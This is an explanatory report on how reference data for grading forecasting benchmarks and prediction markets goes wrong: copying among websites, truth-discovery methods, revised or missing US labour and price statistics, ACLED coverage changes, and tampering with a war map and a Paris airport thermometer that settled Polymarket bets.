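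Li and colleagues found two groups of stock sites that shared data. One was a group of 11 sites that took their figures from a company called Financial Content and were 92 percent accurate. The other was a pair of sites that had merged and were 75 percent accurate. They also found five groups among the flight sites, including one of five sites that were 71 percent accurate and one of four that were 53 percent accurate. They could identify these groups without statistics because some sites displayed a partner's logo, some embedded another site's search form, and some passed the user's query on to another site.

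Keeping one randomly chosen site from each group and voting again raised accuracy from 90.8 to 92.3 percent for stocks, and from 86.4 to 92.7 percent for flights. Accuracy rose more for flights because more of the copied flight data was wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to a vote among AI resolvers that all read one page.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

Voting gives every source the same weight, however reliable it is. Giving more weight to the reliable sources would be better, but identifying them requires knowing the right answers. Methods for truth discovery, also called data fusion, start with provisional answers, use them to estimate how reliable each source is, use those estimates to improve the answers, and repeat.

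*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) explains one such method with an example about where five database researchers work. Here are the answers from three sources. Source A is always right.

| Researcher | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW |

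Voting gets four researchers right and ties on Carey. To break the tie, the method gives each source a weight that depends on its accuracy *A* and on the number *n* of possible wrong answers:

weight = *nA* / (1 − *A*)

A source's weight is how often it gives the true answer (*A*) divided by how often it gives any particular false answer ((1 − *A*)/*n*). An answer's score is the product of the weights of the sources that give it. If no source gives a possible answer, its score is 1. The probability that an answer is true is its score divided by the total score of all possible answers.

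Suppose at first that every source is 80 percent accurate and that each researcher has five possible wrong answers. Every source then has a weight of 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20. For Stonebraker, MIT scores 20 × 20 = 400, Berkeley scores 20, and the four answers that no source gives score 4 in total. MIT therefore has a probability of 400/424, or 94 percent, and Berkeley has 5 percent. The same calculation gives 94 percent for DeWitt at MSR and for Halevy at Google. Bernstein at MSR is nearly certain, and the three employers listed for Carey get 32 percent each.

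The next step is to re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability of its answers. A comes out at 83 percent, B at 65 percent and C at 47 percent, and their new weights are 24.3, 9.3 and 4.5. For Carey, the probability of UCI is now

24.3 / (24.3 + 9.3 + 4.5 + 3) = 0.59

The tie has broken in favor of the right answer because A agreed with the other sources more often elsewhere. Another round raises that answer's probability to about 70 percent.

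This method's weakness is that it measures reliability by agreement. Dong and colleagues add two sources to the example, D and E, which both copy C, though E makes a copying mistake. Voting is now wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Running one round of the method on all five sources, from the same starting point, gives an estimated accuracy of 98 percent for C and only 42 percent for A. A is actually right about all five researchers, and C about only two. Further rounds start from those estimates, so the copied errors gain even more weight.

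### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Two good sources often agree because both are right, so agreement alone is weak evidence of copying. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence, because there are usually many possible wrong answers and independent sources seldom share one.

Suppose two sources are each 80 percent accurate and each question has five possible wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.8 percent of questions. If one copies 80 percent of its answers from the other, they give the same wrong answer on 16.2 percent. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 20. Each shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, because independent sources would both be right 64 percent of the time and copying raises this to 77 percent. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

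In the example, C and D share three mistakes and two right answers, which multiplies the odds of copying by nearly 12,000. A and B share three right answers and disagree twice, which multiplies those odds by about 0.07. Once the method assigns a high probability to D copying C, it counts D's vote at about a fifth of its normal strength rather than ignoring it, because D may have found some answers independently.

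The calculation requires knowing which shared answers are mistakes, which is what the method is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues therefore look for copying from the first round, before copied answers can be accepted as true and shared mistakes mistaken for correct answers.

Dong and colleagues tested the approach by using 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores to find each book's authors. For 100 random books, they compared the results with the names on the cover. The cover is a better reference than a vote among websites because it is what the listings are supposed to describe. Simple voting was right for 71 percent of the books. Accounting for the stores' reliability raised this to 79 percent, accounting for copying instead raised it to 83 percent, and accounting for both raised it to 87 percent. Being widely copied was no sign of quality, since a vote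 among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58 percent of the books.

### Did combining beat the best single source?

Li and colleagues ran simple voting and 15 more elaborate methods on the stock and flight data. When scoring single sources, they counted a missing value as a failure, so the figures in the third row of the table below depend on coverage as well as accuracy.

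| Approach | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Simple voting after removing known copies | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Best single source | 93% | 91% |
| Best elaborate method | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Worst elaborate method | 76.4% | 70.8% |

For stocks, the best method did no better than the best single source. For flights, it did about three percentage points better, but some of that gain came from filling in values that individual sources lacked. About 98 percent of the values Orbitz supplied were correct, but it supplied only 87 percent of the values needed. A grader may gain little accuracy from combining dozens of sources if one good source already covers the question.

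The best method also differed between the two subjects. For stocks, it was one that estimated each site's reliability separately for each kind of figure, such as prices or dividends. For flights, it was the one that detected copying. Each did worse than simple voting on the other dataset, with the stock method scoring 83.3 percent on flights and the flight method scoring 89.2 percent on stocks. Someone grading a benchmark has to choose a method before seeing the answers, and on these results could easily have chosen one less accurate than simple voting.

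Most of the 15 methods did worse than simple voting: 10 on the stock data and 11 on the flight data. With flights, the usual reason was the same as in the example of the five researchers. Groups of copying sites agreed with each other, so the methods rated them as reliable and marked down the sites that had the truth. With stocks, the copy detector went wrong because it treated numbers very close to the truth as false. Many sites had slightly different rounded versions of the same correct figure, and the detector counted these as a shared mistake.

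Some methods did better over the whole month. The method that treated each kind of figure separately averaged 94.1 percent for stocks and 95.6 percent for flights, compared with 92.2 and 88.7 percent for simple voting. The copy detector averaged 98.7 percent for flights but only 88.4 percent for stocks.

Adding sources helped only up to a point. Li and colleagues added sites in order of how many correct values each supplied, starting with the highest. For most methods, the results peaked at the fifth stock site and the ninth flight site and then declined, by as much as 4 points for stocks.

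Better information about the sources helped more than a cleverer formula. When Li and colleagues gave the copy-detecting method the sites' measured accuracies and the list of known copies, it scored 95.8 percent for stocks and 96.0 percent for flights, the highest of any method on both. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the accuracies were measured on the same reference values used for the test. But for flights, removing the known copies before a vote was enough to gain 6.3 of the 7.9 points that separated simple voting from the best method. A record of where each site got its data would have made that possible without having to detect the copying.

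The remaining errors also show the limits of the reference values. Li and colleagues examined 20 mistakes by the best stock method and found that in four of them the method had chosen a more precise version of the reference value, so it was not really wrong. They also examined 20 mistakes by the best flight method. In seven of these, more than half of the sites contradicted the airline, and better information about the sites would not have helped. The study counts the airline as right in all seven. That is probably correct in most of them, given how much copying there was, but the data do not rule out an error on the airline's page.

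### Newer measurements

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) studied Wikipedia, which directly supplies answers to AI benchmarks, in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They drew 700 random facts from a copy of the English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024, and an AI agent searched the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradicted them. The agent flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the 700 (99 percent confidence interval: 1.6 to 5.0 percent).

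This figure is a minimum for contradictions, because the agent may have missed some. It is not an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct side of a contradiction, and a false statement that no other article contradicts goes unnoticed. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, 55 percent were about numbers, and about two in five of those were off by one, often in a date.

Semnani and colleagues also checked two test sets whose answers come from Wikipedia. In AmbigQA, whose questions are supposed to have a single answer, 4.0 percent of the answers contradicted something else in Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test, 7.3 percent of the claims labeled as supported did. A system that found the conflicting article could reasonably have given the opposite verdict and been marked wrong.

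Wikidata is a database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a test that estimates the size of AI models from how many obscure facts they know, and includes an audit of 557 questions based on Wikidata. About 95 percent of founding years passed a check against the web, but only half of screenwriters and a quarter of company headquarters did. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. The individual percentages are rough because they rest on only about 120 web checks across all kinds of fact. The broad pattern is plausible, since companies can move without their founding years changing.

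The audit also showed that a wrong answer key can make a question look difficult. The test sorts its questions into seven levels by which models can answer them. When the audit corrected wrong answers, those questions dropped from the seventh level to the fifth, because models that the old key had marked wrong were right. A benchmark that selects questions because strong models fail them will therefore tend to collect errors from its source.

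House sales provide the clearest modern evidence on shared origin. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared sale prices from two large American data brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, with the official records of Cook County, Illinois, for 2018 to 2021. Of the approximately 130,000 sales matched for each broker, roughly 1.5 percent had prices that were off by more than 5 percent. In more than half of these cases, the broker's price was two-thirds of the true one. The likely explanation is that the brokers sometimes calculate a price from the tax paid on the sale. Using the wrong town's tax rate, or confusing the buyer's share of the tax with the seller's, would produce such errors.

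Smith and colleagues also tested their reference values by looking up the original deeds for a random sample of 37 disagreements with each broker. The deed supported the county in 33 of the disagreements with Cotality and 36 of those with ATTOM. The county's records are therefore a far better standard than either broker's, though they contain some errors.

ATTOM had 1,976 wrong prices and Cotality had 1,919. Both were wrong on 1,512 of the same sales, whereas we would expect about 30 if their errors were independent. In 99.8 percent of these shared errors, both brokers gave the same wrong price. Checking ATTOM against Cotality would therefore have exposed at most about a quarter of ATTOM's wrong prices.

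One probable cause is a 2018 antitrust settlement that required Cotality to share its data with ATTOM, but Smith and colleagues cannot rule out that the brokers use similar methods to infer prices. Brokers generally do not publish how they obtained a figure, so a customer who bought both datasets as a precaution would have had little chance of noticing.

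## Official statistics that are revised, late or never published

Prediction markets and forecasting questions depend on the monthly jobs figures and the consumer price index (CPI), both published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS routinely revises the jobs figures, and comparing two copies of a figure cannot reveal that it will change next month. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 also left the BLS without a CPI for October.

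### Why the jobs figures change

The headline jobs number is the monthly change in how many people are on payrolls outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they employed, and uses models for workplaces it cannot survey, as the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* explains. BLS publishes a first estimate about three weeks after the period it covers and revises it in each of the next two months.

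From 2020 to 2023, BLS had collected an average of 68.3 percent of survey responses by the first estimate, 89.0 percent by the second and 92.8 percent by the third. Late replies matter because employment has often changed differently at those businesses than at the ones that replied early, according to BLS's *Why are there revisions to jobs numbers?* (2013). New data also change the correction for seasonal swings. The seasonally adjusted figure for September 2024 rose by 32,000 between the second and third estimates, but the unadjusted figure rose by only 3,000, so nearly all of that revision came from the seasonal correction.

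According to a BLS table, the first and third estimates have differed by an average of 57,000 jobs since 1979 and 51,000 since 2003, ignoring direction. Upward and downward revisions nearly cancel out over the long run, but they can lean one way for a year at a time. BLS revised 11 of the 12 months up in 2021. In 2025, it revised all ten months with both estimates down, by an average of 57,000 jobs, so only the direction was unusual. The estimate for June 2025 went from a gain of 147,000 jobs to a gain of 14,000 and then to a loss of 13,000.

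Once a year, in a step called benchmarking, BLS also aligns its survey's employment figure for March with a nearly complete count from the unemployment insurance tax records that almost all employers must file. The preliminary result of 9 September 2025, quoted by the economics blog Calculated Risk in *Employment* (2025), put March 2025 employment 911,000 below the published level. The final revision was 862,000, or 0.5 percent, according to BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). No revision in the previous ten years had exceeded 0.3 percent.

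The next benchmark revision looks much smaller. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), published on 28 August, put employment in March 2026 only 79,000 below the earlier estimate, with the final figure due in February 2027. Larger errors in individual industries partly cancelled out in that total. The survey had overcounted retail jobs by 154,600 and undercounted transportation and warehousing jobs by 135,100. BLS also cautions that the survey and the tax-based count each have their own errors, so even a benchmarked figure is an estimate.

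"The final revision" can refer to more than one number. Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* gives the final revision for 2025 as 898,000 rather than 862,000, probably because the first figure is seasonally adjusted and the second is not. A question about whether the revision would exceed 880,000 would need to specify which figure counts.

### One month, four figures

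Suppose a question had asked whether the United States would add more than 240,000 jobs in January 2024. The table lists BLS's monthly estimates and its figure after benchmarking. The last column shows the Brier penalty for a forecaster who said 80 percent.

| When published | Jobs added in January 2024 | Label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 353,000 | Yes | 0.04 |
| March 2024 | 229,000 | No | 0.64 |
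| April 2024 | 256,000 | Yes | 0.04 |
| February 2025, after benchmarking | 119,000 | No | 0.64 |

The 240,000 threshold makes this an extreme case, but changed labels are not rare. BLS has published both a first and a third estimate for 34 months from January 2023 to November 2025. For a monthly question on whether the economy added at least 150,000 jobs, six of the 34 labels would have changed between those estimates, all from "yes" to "no". At a threshold of 200,000, four would have changed. Benchmarking can later change more labels. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) therefore separates the benchmark revision, measured from the third estimate, from the cumulative revision, measured from the first. For January 2024, the benchmark revision was −137,000 and the cumulative revision was −234,000.

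A rule that uses the first release would label the January question "yes". It tests whether forecasters can predict BLS's announcement, including any difference between employers who reply early and those who reply late. Kalshi's annual inflation contract applies this rule by taking the value that BLS shows at 8:31, two minutes after trading stops.

A rule that grades against the value available on a fixed date would give "no" if that date were 31 March 2024 and "yes" if it were 30 April. This rule tests forecasts against an estimate that has had a known time to improve. The date needs to be set using the release calendar, and a benchmark with many monthly questions should use the same delay for each, because otherwise some labels will be based on more complete data than others.

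Using the latest value tests forecasts against the best estimate available at the time of grading, so the label depends on the grading date. The label for January 2024 was "yes" in summer 2024 but has been "no" since at least February 2025. On any given day, this rule also grades old forecasts against benchmarked figures and recent ones against first estimates. The benchmark published each February is for the previous March, so the figure for an April is not fully anchored to the tax records until 22 months later.

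### Archives of earlier figures

A grader can apply any of these rules later if someone has kept the old figures. FRED, a free database of economic series run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, normally shows current values. Its companion archive, ALFRED, stores each value with the period it describes and the dates between which it was the current figure. A user can look up January 2024 employment as it stood on 15 March 2024. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* uses data sets that record past figures this way to measure revisions since 1990.

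BLS's *Technical information* explains that the agency's table of revisions leaves out later benchmark changes. A resolver who used the table to look up the "revised" figure for January 2024 would find 256,000 instead of 119,000 and record "yes".

Archives also make a new kind of reader error possible. The jobs number is the difference between two months' employment levels, which must come from the same vintage. The December 2023 level was 157.304 million before benchmarking and 156.930 million after it. The January 2024 level was 157.049 million after benchmarking. Subtracting the new December level from the January level gives a gain of 119,000, but subtracting the old one by mistake gives a loss of 255,000, a figure BLS never published.

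### The month with no price index

The consumer price index looks like a safer source than the jobs figures. BLS's *Revisions* does not list it among the programs that BLS regularly revises to include late data. BLS does recalculate seasonal adjustments every year, which can change up to five years of adjusted figures, but many inflation contracts use the unadjusted index.

The US federal government shutdown lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025. BLS brought some staff back to finish the September Consumer Price Index, which it published on 24 October instead of 15 October, but nobody collected October's prices. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that collecting the prices afterward would have been costly and potentially inaccurate, because the surveys do not rely on people's memories. BLS therefore never published an overall index for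 October.

BLS published October's payroll figure in December together with November's, according to New India Abroad's *US cancels release of CPI report for October because of government shutdown*, but October's unemployment rate will never be known. BLS's table of revisions lists the October payroll figure of −105,000 as a second estimate, with no first estimate. The resolver of a question about "the first estimate" would have to decide whether that number counts. BLS later changed the figure to −173,000.

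Kalshi warned in its *CFTC Regulation 40.6 Amendment Regarding Contracts whose Source Agencies may be affected* (2023) that, without a new rule, all contracts would settle "No" if the data did not arrive in time. "Inflation above 3 percent" and "inflation below 3.1 percent" would then both settle "No", although at least one of them must be true. The new rule extended the deadline to the release of the data or six months after a government shutdown, whichever came sooner. Robinhood's *CPI in October* shows the same clause in a contract for October 2026.

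Extending a deadline does not help when a figure is never published. Kalshi's annual inflation contract handles that case with a thirteen-month formula, which gives about 3.3 percent for October 2025, compared with a twelve-month rate of 3.0 percent for September.

Polymarket's October contract on annual inflation named the BLS report as its source but did not say what would happen without one. Struct's *Will annual inflation increase by 3.0% in October?* shows the last trades valuing "Yes" at 99.9 cents, so traders evidently expected the market to settle on September's rate. Orrery's *The market moved* shows a contract on monthly inflation of 0.3 percent in October reaching 100 cents. Polymarket added a fallback to the terms for November. Struct's *Will annual inflation increase by 3.0% in November?* shows that the market would wait until the next scheduled report and then use the most recent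 month with data.

These fallbacks can give opposite labels. Kalshi's formula gives "yes" and September's rate gives "no" on whether annual inflation would exceed 3.1 percent in October. Reusing September's rate also meant that, after 24 October, anyone who expected that fallback could look up the answer without forecasting October's prices. Annulling the question is more sensible for a benchmark, and Bosse and colleagues annulled one because of the shutdown.

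### Substitutes for a missing figure

The Treasury still needed an October index because it issues bonds whose payments follow consumer prices. When a month is missing, it calculates an index by assuming that prices rose at the average monthly pace of the previous year, which NISA's *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report* puts at 0.25 percent. This gave an October index of 325.604, and U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* commits the department to using that number for its payments even if BLS later reports the real one.

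The substitute may not be a good estimate of October's prices. The U.S. Treasury's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025) lists the index at 324.800 in September and 324.122 in November, both lower than the substitute. Inflation swaps, which are private contracts on the same index, had a separate rule that gave 325.174, The Dallas Express reported. For its seasonal calculations, BLS filled such gaps with the geometric mean of the September and November values, which would put the overall index at about 324.461.

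A resolver who looked for a second source could think the Treasury's number was better supported than it is. CRSP (2025), which publishes a research database on Treasury securities, also used 325.604 for October, but the two figures share an origin and neither measures October's prices. CRSP planned to replace the number if BLS released an October figure, whereas the Treasury would keep it.

The gap also affected later months. BLS carried September's prices forward into October and compared November's prices with them. For rents, it interviews a different sixth of its sample each month, so it had last visited the October group in April. Carrying those April rents forward made October rent growth zero. California's Legislative Analyst's Office concluded that these procedures probably made BLS underestimate November price growth. In Bloomberg's *'Swiss Cheese' CPI Report Raises Doubts About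 US Price Data* (2025), economists agreed that something was wrong with the data.

BLS defended its choice by saying that its existing method was documented and tested, and that a last-minute judgment could have looked like manipulation. The low rent figure would correct itself only when BLS visited the October group again in April 2026. That visit would capture twelve months of rent increases, which the usual formula treats as six months' worth. If rents had been rising steadily by 0.3 percent a month, the formula would give about 0.6 percent for April. A question about rent growth in either October or April could then get a wrong label even though BLS applied its published method correctly, and waiting for a revision would not help.

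### ForecastBench and a changing record of conflict

ForecastBench grades questions about datasets against the latest value. The version Karger and colleagues describe has 4,375 such questions in its bank: 3,220 from ACLED (which records political violence and protests), 509 from Yahoo Finance, 428 from Wikipedia, 166 from FRED and 52 from DBnomics (which collects economic data from many providers). For each question, forecasters give probabilities for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The system collects new values every night and updates the leaderboard.

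Under this rule, a new value replaces the old one whether the change is a planned revision or the correction of a mistake. If a value is withdrawn, the rule alone does not determine whether to use an earlier figure, keep waiting or annul the question. For questions from forecasting platforms, ForecastBench instead bases a definitive score on the platform's ruling once the platform has resolved the question. A FRED question and a Polymarket question about the same statistic could therefore have different labels after a revision.

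A changed value can also change several labels. Half of the questions that ForecastBench gives to AI models combine two simpler questions and ask for the probability of each of the four possible pairs of answers. Exactly one pair is correct, so changing the answer to one of the simpler questions changes two of the four labels.

ACLED's *Update Log* describes regular additions and corrections as better information becomes available, and these can be large. In November 2024, ACLED added more than 15,000 events in Myanmar, some of them almost seven years old. On 17 June 2025, it added 13,802 events and at least 24,000 deaths to its record of the war in Ukraine, going back to February 2022.

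Some of the delays are predictable. One ACLED partner in Brazil supplies about 95 events a month, one to three months late, so counts for the latest months are always too low. A question about whether violence has risen since an earlier, more complete month will therefore tend to resolve "no" at first. The latest-value rule works well here because the label can change when the missing events arrive. It also works for Nigeria, where in March 2025 ACLED lost a partner that supplied about 20 percent of events, then published data a year later that filled most of the gap.

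Other gaps may never close. In June 2025, ACLED lost a source that had contributed about 65 percent of its events in Benin. If the remaining sources kept recording the same share of events as before, a question about whether the count would rise by at least 10 percent could resolve "yes" only if the number of actual events more than tripled. In Somalia, a new local network began supplying information that month and raised the weekly count by about 50 percent. ACLED's earlier data do not include this extra coverage, so the count could rise by that much with no change in the violence.

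A grader that only reads the latest number would miss these changes in coverage. ACLED publishes a list of the changes with their dates and often their sizes, so an automated resolver could check it before comparing two periods. Annulling the affected questions seems better than scoring forecasters on whether they predicted that ACLED would lose a partner.

### Whether to wait for the better number

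BLS publishes early estimates because people want them quickly, and it maintains that revisions do not indicate a problem with the survey's design. On this view, 353,000 was a reasonable estimate of job growth in January 2024 given the replies received by then, and its later revision reflects uncertainty rather than a mistake. If a question asks what BLS will announce, a forecaster who predicted the announcement deserves credit even if BLS revises the figure a year later.

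That is a good defense of BLS, but it is a weaker defense of a grader who uses the figure to decide whether the economy added more than 240,000 jobs, because a yes-or-no label leaves out the estimate's uncertainty. For questions about the economy itself, the benchmarked figure is better evidence, since it rests on records from nearly all employers.

But waiting would tie up traders' money in a market, and a training system like FutureWorld, which rewards a model the next evening, could not wait 22 months for a jobs figure. A benchmark could publish a provisional score based on the first release and a final one after a fixed delay long enough for the main revisions. Unlike the latest-value rule, this would keep old and new forecasts comparable.

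The grader could also delay a label only when the first estimate is close to the threshold. For the monthly question about 150,000 jobs, it could have waited for the third estimate whenever the first was within 60,000 of the threshold, roughly the size of an average revision. That would have delayed 15 of the 34 labels, including five of the six that changed. The sixth was for March 2025, when the estimate fell from 228,000 to 120,000.

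## A war map and an airport thermometer altered while bets depended on them

Statistics offices usually revise figures to make them more accurate and announce the changes, but someone may also alter a source to get a particular answer. In November 2025 a false Russian advance appeared on a map of the war in Ukraine, and in April 2026 a thermometer at a Paris airport recorded two sudden jumps that France's weather service blames on tampering. Polymarket was using both sources to settle bets, and traders who had backed very unlikely outcomes won.

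### The crossroads in Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes a daily interactive map of who controls which parts of Ukraine, and Polymarket often uses it to settle bets. In mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 active contracts on the war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket*. One, with about $1.3 million in bets, was on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November.

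Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that shortly before the contract resolved, ISW's map began to show Russian forces in control of a key intersection in the town, although nothing else suggested such an advance. The contract resolved "Yes", and by the following morning the map no longer showed the advance. Some traders stood to make a profit of 33,000 percent, which means they had paid about 0.3 cents a share.

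Reports differ on when the false advance appeared on the map. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts it just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (5:48 a.m. in Washington). ISW dated the edit to "the night of November 15-16 EST", which began about twelve hours later. 404 Media may have the wrong time zone, since 10:48 p.m. in Washington would fit ISW's account, but nobody has confirmed this. All the reports place the edit first, then the payout, then the removal. The false advance stayed up for one night at most if ISW's date is right, but could have stayed up for about a day if 404 Media's time is right.

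In a statement on 17 November, ISW called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved". It said the edit was gone before normal work began on 16 November and had not affected later maps. ISW did not mention betting in the statement. The next day, it removed the name of one of its geospatial researchers from its website and the map's credits. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this.

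The terms of a related contract on the same intersection, with a deadline of 21 November, show how such an edit could decide the outcome. According to the copy on Struct, the intersection would count as captured if any part of it was red on ISW's map by the deadline. After a capture, "any subsequent loss of control will not be considered", so the answer could change from "no" to "yes" but not back. Correcting the map could not reverse a "yes", because removing an error looks the same on the map as a successful Ukrainian counterattack.

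Another clause seems to describe the edit exactly: "Any temporary glitches or errors in the map will not be considered." But the terms included no test for recognizing an error and no waiting period for one to come to light. A resolver who opened the map that night would have seen a red intersection and no sign that anything was wrong, and ISW's explanation came only after the payout.

### Why the backup map was never a check

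The sister contract named a second map, made by the Ukrainian project DeepState, but only for use "if the ISW map is rendered unavailable". If both maps became permanently unavailable, a consensus of credible reporting could settle the contract. Kalshi's template for economic statistics ranks its sources the same way.

This rule sends the resolver to the second map only when the first is unavailable. A map showing a false advance is still available, so the rule doesn't protect against false answers, however good the backup is. Suppose the first map is available for 99 percent of contracts and wrong for 2 percent of those, while the second map is always right. Then 0.99 × 0.02 = 1.98 percent of the labels are wrong, because the backup is used only for the remaining 1 percent of contracts.

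Comparing the maps every time would work better, but it would also produce false alarms. Suppose both maps are always available, the first is wrong on 2 percent of contracts and the second on 5 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068

or 6.8 percent of contracts. Both are wrong on only 0.1 percent, so the comparison exposes 95 percent of the first map's errors. But in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements the first map is right, and someone has to investigate them all.

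### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket's daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris depended on a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Both jumps set the day's highest temperature. On 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume for Paris that month.

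No other station in the area recorded the second jump, according to an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, said much the same about the Charles de Gaulle readings in DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, had also flagged both spikes.

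The reported winnings look inconsistent, partly because they belong to different people. Euronews (2026) gives the largest sum for a single day.

| Report | 6 April | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| DL News | Nearly $14,000, plus $2,200 on a second bet by the same trader | More than $3,000, by another trader |
| NPR | Not given | $21,398 profit on a $119 bet |
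| Euronews | Almost €30,000 | Not given |

The Euronews figure is probably the sum of the main winnings from the two days, $14,000 and $20,000, which is about €30,000. Euronews also wrongly dates the second spike to 19 April, the day Polymarket changed weather stations. A grader using this article as its second source would have introduced an error.

Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and its data. It then filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system, based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". In late April the police were investigating and had not announced a cause or a suspect. In July, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reported that the national gambling regulator had ordered internet providers to block the platform.

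On 19 April, Polymarket switched from the station under suspicion to one at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but the bets still depended on one thermometer.

### What makes a source worth altering

A trader who buys shares at price *p* and wins makes a profit of (1 − *p*)/*p* for every dollar staked. At 50 cents a share, that is one dollar. The trader who turned $119 into a profit of $21,398 paid an average of about 0.55 cents a share and so made about $180 per dollar. Someone who can change a source therefore earns the most per dollar by producing an answer that almost nobody expects, but can buy only as many shares as other traders will sell at that price.

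Both contracts also let a brief false reading decide the final answer. One red patch on the map was enough for the intersection to count as captured, and a day's highest temperature depends on a single reading. A contract on the day's average temperature would have been much harder to influence, because a reading 5°C too high for half an hour raises a 24-hour average by only about 0.1°C.

People who run these sources may have no interest in the bets. ISW objected to the use of its maps for gambling, "for which we emphatically do not give consent". Pilots and air traffic controllers use airport weather readings to choose runways and set the spacing between aircraft, so tampering with them can endanger people who have nothing to do with the betting. An Israeli journalist said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes, according to Insurance Journal. In *Different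 Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, the legal scholars Macey and Enriques (2026) list "corruption-prone event contracts" as a concern alongside insider trading and manipulation.

People have less reason to alter a forecasting benchmark's sources when no money is at stake. But a benchmark that reuses Polymarket's rulings, as ForecastBench does, also takes on any errors caused by bettors altering the sources behind those rulings.

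### Would other safeguards have worked?

Using the median of nearby stations would have stopped the Paris spikes from deciding the bets. If two neighboring stations had recorded highs of 18.3°C and 18.6°C that day, the median would have been 18.6°C with either Charles de Gaulle's afternoon high of 18.8°C or the false reading of 21.9°C. Altering one station out of three can't raise the median above the higher of the other two readings. With five stations, someone would have to alter three to raise the median above all the unaltered readings.

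The order of the grader's calculations matters. If it finds each station's highest reading and then takes the median, someone could change the result by altering the readings of two of the three stations at different times of day. If it takes the median every minute and then finds the highest value, the two alterations have to coincide. Neither order helps if someone alters the readings in a computer system that collects them from every station.

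However, the median measures something slightly different from a single station's reading. The true temperature can differ between stations a few kilometers apart, and a few tenths of a degree is enough to put the answer in another one-degree bracket. Using the median is acceptable if the terms specify it from the start, but introducing it after a suspicious reading would change the bet.

A second map would probably have exposed the Myrnohrad edit, because there were no other indications of an advance. But a disagreement between maps is only a warning, as an earlier case shows. On 29 October, shortly before another contract resolved, ISW's map showed that Russia had taken a railway in Kupiansk, while two other maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, did not. Some traders suspected foul play, but Responsible Statecraft notes how hard it is to locate a front line during fighting. Mapmakers can honestly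 disagree, or one may learn of an advance before the others.

How a contract uses the second map also affects who can exploit the contract. If both maps must show red for a "yes", producing a false "yes" requires altering both, but producing a false "no" requires altering only one. If any disagreement cancels the contract, a trader who expects to lose can get a refund by altering either map. Having a person review disagreements avoids both problems but is slower and more expensive.

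The second map's owner may also refuse to let it be used, so a contract cannot rely on it. Meduza reports that after another website combined DeepState's map with Polymarket bets in November 2025, DeepState complained that it had not authorized a bookmaker to use its work, and the website removed the map.

**A waiting period** would have been enough for Myrnohrad. If the terms had required the intersection to stay red for 48 hours, the edit would not have met them on either version of the timeline. A 24-hour rule would have left little margin if 404 Media's time is right. Waiting until 18 November would also have let the resolver read ISW's statement. The drawbacks are that traders' money stays locked up for longer, and that a real advance would no longer count if Ukrainian forces reversed it within two days.

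Waiting alone would not have fixed the Paris answer. A correct map replaced the false one, but a thermometer's readings stay in the record unless someone removes them. Infoclimat's members noticed the first spike the same evening, so a one-day delay would have helped if the resolver had been required to consider such reports. Waiting for official confirmation would have taken much longer, because Météo-France's complaint became public around 23 April, eight days after the second spike and seventeen after the first.

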